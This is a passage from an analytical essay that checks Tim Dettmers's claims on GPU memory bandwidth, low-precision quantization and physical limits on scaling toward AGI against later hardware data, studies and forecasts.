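| Chip and precision | Tile | Loads, his method | Time | Loads, recount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, 16 bits | 128 × 128 | 1,024 | 52 µs | 128 | 7.0 µs |
| V100, 32 bits | 64 × 64 | 16,384 | about 280 µs | 1,024 | 18.6 µs |
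| V100, 16 bits | 96 × 96 | 3,993 | 76 µs | 363 | 7.4 µs |
| V100, 8 bits | 128 × 128 | 1,024 | 18 µs | 128 | 2.3 µs |

At 16 bits, the GPU now takes about 6% longer than the TPU instead of 46%. Most of the original gap came from the counting error, which multiplied the TPU's loads by 8 and the GPU's by 11. Loading a tile of A for every product as well would double both times and leave the difference at about 6%.

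The recount also makes another TPU advantage more important. The TPU could add a bias or apply a non-linear function during the multiplication, while a GPU at the time had to write the result to memory and read it back. Dettmers estimates that each such operation slows the GPU by 1.6%. The extra traffic is about 1 MB, which is small compared with 70 MB but not with the recounted 6.7 MB, so the slowdown is nearer 16%. With two such operations after the multiplication, the GPU would take 40% longer than the TPU. GPU libraries now combine these steps too.

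Dettmers expected his model to be within about 30% of the real run times. That margin is too wide to show which chip is faster when the difference is 6%. One reader pointed to a benchmark in which the V100 was about as fast as the TPU at training ResNet-50.

Readers found other mistakes, and Dettmers accepted several corrections:

- He had put a read from L1 cache at 5–6 cycles and one from GPU memory at about 500. A reader cited the measurements of the V100, which show 28 cycles for L1 and about 375 for GPU memory.
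- He had written that Tensor Cores usually reach no more than a few percent of their top speed. When the reader cited the 90% result, he agreed that they do well with very large matrices. He put two 1024 × 1024 matrices at around 30% and his BERT example at about 10%.
- He had confused the number of TPU chips that Google used, and promised to update the figures. The post still has 64 V100s training BERT-Large in 5⅓ days but eight of them taking 21, when the same amount of work would take eight GPUs 43 days.

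He was less willing to accept that the L2 cache could reduce reads from the GPU's main memory. Both matrices together take up only 2.5 MB, so they fit in the V100's 6 MB of L2, and the GPU might need to read them from main memory just once. Dettmers replied that programmers can't control what stays in L2, and that L2 is not much faster than GPU memory anyway. His first objection is fair, but *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* gives 2,155 GB/s for L2 and 750 GB/s for GPU memory, a nearly threefold difference. By 2023 he had come to see large caches as useful. He estimated that the 72 MB of L2 in RTX 40 cards makes the multiplications in BERT-Large 1.5 to 2 times as fast, because the matrices fit.

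### Has arithmetic outgrown bandwidth?

If arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, bandwidth limits the speed of more calculations. This table compares the two on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the V100 (2017) to the Rubin (2026).

| GPU | Precision | Trillion FLOP/s | Bandwidth | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 bits | 125 | 0.9 TB/s | 139 |
| A100 | 16 bits | 312 | 1.555 TB/s | 201 |
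| Rubin | 16 bits | 4,000 | 22 TB/s | 182 |
| Blackwell | 4 bits | 10,000 | 7.9 TB/s | 1,270 |
| Rubin, training | 4 bits | 35,000 | 22 TB/s | 1,590 |
| Rubin, inference | 4 bits | 50,000 | 22 TB/s | 2,270 |

The V100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet (2019). Wccftech reprints the company's 16-bit figures for Rubin, and Tom's Hardware reports the 4-bit ones. The Blackwell row is calculated from Nvidia's statements that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit inference (running a finished model) and has 2.8 times the bandwidth. Wccftech reports the bandwidth statement.

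At 16-bit precision, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has hardly changed since the A100. From the V100 to Rubin, arithmetic became 32 times as fast and memory bandwidth 24 times as high. Pope also calls the ratio "reasonably stable" from the A100 to the B100, a Blackwell chip.

The ratio is much higher at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets Rubin move four times as many numbers per second, but makes inference arithmetic 12.5 times as fast. Memory therefore becomes the bottleneck more often, and a company that runs a model at 4 bits needs batches about three times as large to keep the chip busy.

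### Fewer bits per number

Lower precision is the remedy Dettmers has worked on most. In the TPU post he calculated that the TPU would be 5.3 times as fast as a GPU at 32 bits, but that a GPU at 8 bits would be 3 times as fast as the TPU at 16 bits. He concluded that precision matters much more than the choice of chip.

That conclusion still holds after the recount. Going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the V100's loading time by a factor of 2.5, and going from 16 to 8 cuts it by a factor of 3.2, compared with a 6% difference between the chips. Each gain is more than twofold because smaller numbers also allow larger tiles, which the GPU reloads less often. Real speedups can be smaller. Dettmers points out that 8-bit Tensor Cores could not multiply by a transposed matrix (one with its rows and columns swapped), which the backward pass requires. In his own 8-bit experiments, he kept a second copy of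 the weights for this and lost a good part of the speedup.

Storing the weights in fewer bits directly speeds up text generation for a single user. At 4 bits, 7 billion weights take up 3.5 GB, and the A100 can read them in 2.3 milliseconds instead of 9. The loss of accuracy limits how few bits can be used.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, asked how many bits each weight should have to make a model as accurate as possible when the total number of bits is fixed. For example, a model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits takes as much memory as one with 60 billion at 4 bits. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on five families of language models with 19 million to 176 billion weights. They rounded the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, left the inputs at 16 bits, and tested the models on four sets of questions about language and common sense.

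For the same total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits per weight to 4, then fell at 3. A larger model at 4 bits is therefore usually more accurate than a smaller one at higher precision. The only exception was the largest BLOOM model, which did slightly but not significantly better at 3 bits. At 3 bits, the largest models of two other families, OPT and Pythia, did little better than guessing.

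The rounding method also matters. The usual method divides a block of weights by the largest of them and rounds each to one of a few allowed values. If a block contains 0.2, 0.09, 0.05 and 3.0, and the allowed values are 15 evenly spaced ones from −3 to 3, the steps are 0.43 wide and the three small weights all round to zero. Without the 3.0, the steps would be 0.03 wide and none of the three would round to zero. Using small blocks limits this error to the weights that share a block with an outlier. With 64 weights per block and a 16-bit scaling constant for each block, the constants add 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight. For the Pythia models, going from blocks of 1,024 to blocks of 64 improved accuracy almost as much as adding a whole bit per weight.

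The choice of allowed values also mattered. The best format spaced them so that each represented the same number of weights. The format Dettmers designed in 2015 for sending gradients between GPUs generally did worse.

The result is a good rule of thumb for the rounding methods in the study, but 4 bits is not a fundamental limit. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that GPTQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounding, worked better at 2 bits than their simple rounding did at 3, as long as both used small blocks. They also point out that 5 bits is sometimes a better choice than 4. A 48 GB card can hold a model with 66 billion weights at 5 bits but not one with 175 billion at 4, so its owner may as well use the fifth bit.

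The speed advantage requires a small batch. The GPU reads 4-bit weights but multiplies them with 16-bit inputs, so the arithmetic is no faster. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer put the limit at a batch of about 60 on an RTX 3090 and 200 on an RTX 4090. Below these limits, the time depends almost entirely on reading the weights. They cite a test with a 175-billion-weight model in which 3-bit weights, 5.33 times smaller than 16-bit ones, made generation up to 4.46 times as fast. To get a speedup with large batches, a busy service also needs low-precision inputs and Tensor Cores that can multiply them.

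QLoRA, Dettmers's low-memory method for fine-tuning, builds on these results. It stores weights in 4 bits, using values chosen to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. It also divides the weights into small blocks and compresses each block's scaling constant. The GPU expands the weights to 16 bits whenever it needs them, so QLoRA saves memory but not arithmetic. In the original tests, it matched the accuracy of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

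In January 2023, Dettmers predicted that 4-bit inference would be widespread within a year, and that someone would train a competitive language model at 4 bits within one to two years. His training forecast was a little early. In September 2025, Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its multiplications at 4 bits, and said it was about as accurate as the same model trained at 8 bits. They used blocks of only 16 numbers and kept some sensitive layers at higher precision. By then, 4-bit inference was common. OpenAI had released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format, in blocks of 32.

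## Do memory and interconnect put a ceiling on AI progress?

Dettmers has argued three times, in 2015, 2020 and 2025, that the difficulty of moving data will keep computers from reaching human-level intelligence. The argument depends on two figures, how much computing power human-level intelligence requires and the most that computers will ever deliver. He estimated both in 2015, but in 2025 he gave no figure for what human-level intelligence requires.

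### The brain in FLOP/s

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers disputes a forecast by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and human-like AI by 2030. Kurzweil had multiplied the brain's neurons by their connections and their firing rate. Dettmers objects that a neuron also processes signals in its dendrites, the branches that receive them, so he models each neuron as a small image-recognition network. His estimate is the product of four numbers:

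- 86 billion neurons
- 200 signals per second from each neuron
- 50,000 inputs per neuron (10,000 synapses, or connections, over 5 time steps)
- 1,250 filter values per neuron (5 branches on each of 50 dendrites, over 5 time steps)

The result is 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers calls this a lower bound because it leaves out what genes, proteins and other brain cells contribute.

For the computer side, he used Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer at the time, which scored 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the HPCG benchmark. He chose HPCG because it involves more communication than LINPACK, the usual benchmark. The gap to the brain is a factor of 1.85 million, or 21 doublings. Supercomputers would close it in 2053 at 1.8 years per doubling, or in 2078 at 3 years, his figure for network bandwidth. He also gives 2037 for Moore's law, but that date requires a doubling every year, and Moore's law is usually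 stated as one every two years. He concluded that a date after 2080 was realistic and that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2021 that Dettmers should not have multiplied the inputs by the filter values. Each synapse sits on one branch, yet the formula includes a calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. A simulation could process the synapses first and then combine the results branch by branch, so the two counts would be added instead of multiplied. It could also keep a running state for each neuron and skip silent synapses. Byrnes calculates that these changes would lower Dettmers's estimate by a factor of about 50,000. Instead of giving his own figure, he defers to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose methods mostly give between 10^12 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

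Byrnes also argues that an AI can match the brain's abilities without simulating its biology. Dettmers anticipated this argument in 2015 and called it naive, saying that evolution had heavily optimised the brain because neurons burn so many calories.

But the brain's energy use is also evidence against his estimate. A reader of the essay pointed out that erasing one bit physically requires a minimum amount of energy, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 6 × 10^21 erasures per second, or about six for each FLOP in the estimate. An ordinary chip erases 16 bits when it adds two 16-bit numbers, so the brain can't be doing 10^21 operations of this kind per second. The estimate can only be the compute needed to imitate a brain on a digital computer, which is weak evidence of how much compute an AI with different algorithms would need.

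Computers have also caught up much faster than he expected. Nvidia's Rubin does 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so about 270,000 of them reach 10^21 FLOP/s at top speed. At 20% of top speed, which is typical for training, it takes 1.3 million. If each uses 3 kilowatts including cooling and networking, they need about 4 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis (2026), a newsletter on the chip industry, expects companies to add some 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. The GPUs in them will be spread over many sites and owners, so they won't form the single computer Dettmers had in mind, but he was still decades off. One reason is that he expected deep learning to use supercomputers even less efficiently than the HPCG benchmark does, and Tianhe-2 ran HPCG at under 2% of its LINPACK speed.

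### "Two orders of magnitude"

Dettmers went further in an August 2020 comment on *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, where participants posted their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, signals can't travel faster than light, and larger on-chip memories are slower. He expected the industry to hit all these limits within a couple of years. "Two orders of magnitude of additional capability are realistic", he wrote, and anything more was wishful thinking.

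Dettmers did not say how to measure capability. If he meant the compute used to train a model, the industry had reached his predicted limit by 2024. GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the largest known run four years later took about 5 × 10^25, some 160 times as much. But he allowed another one or two orders of magnitude for networks designed to scale better, such as those that use only some of their weights for each token.

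Much of Dettmers's pessimism came from his definition of AGI. He required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and answers as a competent person would. He said that if AGI may make stupid mistakes and only has to solve problems better than humans on average, he would mostly agree with the AI researcher Ethan Perez. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would lead to AGI, probably around 2029, and spread the rest of the probability mostly over the century. The looser definition therefore moved Dettmers's forecast from never, barring a breakthrough in quantum computing, to possibly within a decade. Their agreement is weak evidence for either view, because Perez says in the thread that he took his scaling limits mostly from conversations with Dettmers.

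Another participant in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* replied that the bandwidth limits come from current technology, not physics. Engineers could stack memory on processors, join many small chips in one package, and connect machines with light instead of copper. Light travels 1,500 km in the time a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next (about 5 milliseconds), so a computer almost as large as the moon could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

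The example shows that the speed of light does not rule out a large, slow machine built like a brain. It is less relevant to how companies now train models, because thousands of GPUs have to wait for each other many times per second.

### The argument of 2025

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* builds on the same physics but relies more on economics. Moving data takes more resources the farther it travels, so memory limits a chip more than arithmetic does. GPU designers have run out of ways around this, and performance per cost peaked around 2018. Each further step in AI progress takes exponentially more resources. Dettmers says better GPUs used to offset that growth but no longer can, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He wrote this in December 2025, so his window runs to the end of 2027.

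Dettmers's premise about distance is sound, but he overstates it by saying that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire grows roughly in proportion to the wire's length. The total is still large. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, lists 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one access to off-chip memory, while a multiplication takes a few picojoules. He also notes that running many tasks in parallel hides memory delays but not limited memory bandwidth.

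It doesn't follow that bandwidth has stopped growing.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers lists the one-off features that he thinks kept GPUs improving: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a unit that fetches tiles, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. But the V100 already had the first three in 2017, before the peak he describes. HBM has also kept improving, which is how memory bandwidth grew 24-fold from the V100 to Rubin.

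Rubin does training arithmetic with 4-bit numbers 280 times as fast as the V100 does with 16-bit numbers. Rubin is 32 times as fast when both chips use 16 bits, and the smaller numbers add a further factor of about 9. Dettmers is right that designers can't keep gaining speed this way for long, since they can halve 4 bits only twice, to 2 bits and then 1.

His claim, however, is about performance per dollar. For that to have stayed the same since the V100, a Rubin would have to cost 24 times as much as a V100 based on bandwidth, or 32 times as much based on 16-bit arithmetic. A V100 sold for roughly $10,000, so a Rubin would have to cost $240,000 or more. Data-centre GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the claim is wrong by a wide margin for these GPUs. Part of the improvement came from using more silicon and power, as a Rubin contains two large chips and uses several times as much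 electricity as a V100.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with his buying guide. In 2023 he credited the A100's bandwidth and the RTX 40 cards' caches with large speedups. Nvidia released these cards after 2018, and neither gain depends on a new number format.

Dettmers has a stronger case on what comes next. He expects further gains only from better HBM and from advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and both are now scarce. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists shortages of memory and chip packaging among the limits on data-centre growth, along with power equipment and grid connections. These shortages could slow scaling within the period he forecasts, but building more factories can increase supply.

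### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered the essay within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Recent large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of the arithmetic their GPUs could do, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training can recover much of the rest. He adds that models lag behind hardware, because the models in use in 2025 were trained on older and smaller clusters than those already under construction.

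The low percentages partly support Dettmers, because GPUs that generate text spend much of their idle time waiting for memory. For training, going from 20% to 60% would triple the useful computing, but training runs have grown by a factor of 4–5 per year, so this would replace less than one year of growth. Fu's point about lagging models is a better answer to a forecast of one or two years, because it means much of the hardware for that period already existed or was on order.

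The two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). They still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's impact will depend on how widely people use it.

### How large can a training run get?

The most careful calculation of a ceiling is in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the largest efficient training run at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, assuming the run lasts at most three months and uses 2024 hardware and methods. A three-month run of that size would average 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than twice Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing rate.

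The limit exists because training a larger model in the same time requires dividing each step among more GPUs, so each GPU gets smaller pieces of the matrices. The arithmetic shrinks faster than the data movement, and beyond a certain size the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data. Speeding up only the arithmetic makes this worse. Epoch AI found a lower limit for the H100 than for the older A100, because Nvidia had increased arithmetic speed more than bandwidth.

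A company willing to waste GPUs could go further, up to what Epoch AI calls the latency wall. This limit comes from the delay of each message, however many GPUs there are. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A model with N weights needs about 20N tokens of training text, a common rule for getting the best result from a given amount of computing. With 4 million tokens per mini-batch, a model with 360 trillion weights takes 1.8 billion training steps.
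2. Three months contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each step may take 4.3 milliseconds.
3. If the model has 120 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, each step contains 480 exchanges, one after another.
4. Each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, however little data it carries. The 480 exchanges take 4.3 milliseconds, which uses up the whole step.

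Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so this model would need roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, no number of GPUs could train a larger model in three months.

Epoch AI expected the industry to reach the lower limit in about three years, which means late 2027, the end of Dettmers's window. By its own figures, it would probably take a little longer, because going from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP is a 400-fold increase, which takes about four years if compute grows 4–5 times per year. Both dates are close to Dettmers's, and they come from an independent analysis of data movement.

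But the limit depends heavily on the size of the mini-batch. With larger mini-batches, training takes fewer steps and each GPU does more work between exchanges. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that the useful size grows quickly with the amount of training data, whereas researchers had assumed that very large mini-batches waste examples. Using the study's formula raises Epoch AI's limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which allows another three years or so of growth. Training for longer than three months would also raise the limit. Scaling could continue past the lower limit, but each further increase would be more expensive.

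### Exponential resources

Dettmers's claim that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources is well supported. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes the same point, and finds that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power has doubled every 10 months since 2020, or grown by a factor of 2.3 per year. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 4.5 per year, their share of the stock will double every year. If the largest run uses 5% of the stock today, the largest run four to five years from now would need all of it.

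So growth at the recent pace has to end, though this calculation puts the end in the early 2030s. Dettmers gives no calculation for his figure of one or two years. It seems to rest on his belief that GPUs have stopped improving, and on his estimate that in 2026 or 2027 companies will run out of ways to improve the design of whole racks and data centres.

He also leaves out how quickly the resources needed for a given result shrink. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold per year. Better chips can account for only a small part of that, so the rest has to come from better training methods, smaller models and more efficient software. These improvements can offset the exponential costs even if GPUs no longer do. The evidence isn't conclusive,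 because repeating a result cheaply is easier than getting a new one, and only new results advance the state of the art.

AI agents have also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Dettmers had said that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau, with no meaningful improvements to follow. At least on this index, the year after his essay brought by far the largest improvement so far.

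Dettmers predicted an end only to gains from more computing, and a score doesn't show whether a gain came from that or from better research. Google provided more direct evidence when it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in October 2026. Scaling was therefore still producing gains at one leading lab ten months into the period his prediction covers. *Datacenters 2027*, the SemiAnalysis forecast of 50 gigawatts, suggests that new hardware will be plentiful until that period ends, although SemiAnalysis calls 2028 less secure because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

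### Can AI improve itself?

Dettmers rejects the idea that an AI as capable as humans would improve itself faster and faster. He argues that any improvement takes resources, and that a superintelligence would need exponentially more of them to keep progressing, just as human researchers do. In his view, it could fill gaps in what AI can do but not extend the frontier. He also thinks it would find little left to improve, because GPUs, the transformer design and the software for running models are all close to physically optimal.

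The first part of this is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it doesn't show how much faster progress could become before rising costs limit it. The two leading labs with published evidence on this differ. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In October, Google reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The doubling at Anthropic is far from a runaway process, but it is more than one would expect from Dettmers's argument.

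Dettmers's claim that little is left to find is weaker. He doesn't calculate how close the transformer is to a physical optimum, and it is hard to explain why costs fall 13-fold a year if the transformer's users have nothing left to improve.

Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, which makes his conclusion easier to defend. He expects robots to have limited impact because training data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories are already automated, and many of the remaining tasks are not worth automating. An AI that did all office work and all computer-based scientific research would still not be AGI by his definition, so the claim in the essay's title does not rule out such a system.

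### His own use of AI

A month after the AGI essay, Dettmers wrote in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. AI wrote over 95% of the AGI essay. He dictates his thoughts, has an agent turn them into a post in his style, and edits the result. The process takes about three hours instead of several days.

Dettmers expects AI to change the economy as people find uses for it, even if the models hardly improve. But his own attempt to automate email failed. He spent over 100 hours building an agent for it, timed himself, and found that Gmail was faster. He also expects people to keep directing agents even if agents can do everything, because the supply of GPUs is limited and someone has to decide what to use them for.

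In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers says efficiency research has diminishing returns, but he also describes large gains that needed no better hardware. In 2024 he tested a model with 8 billion weights on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and it solved almost none. It kept miscopying function names, so he added a search for the closest existing name, and it solved 7%. Ensuring that its commands always ended with the required tag raised this to 14%, and similar fixes raised it to 24%. GPT-4o, which costs much more to run, solved 25%.
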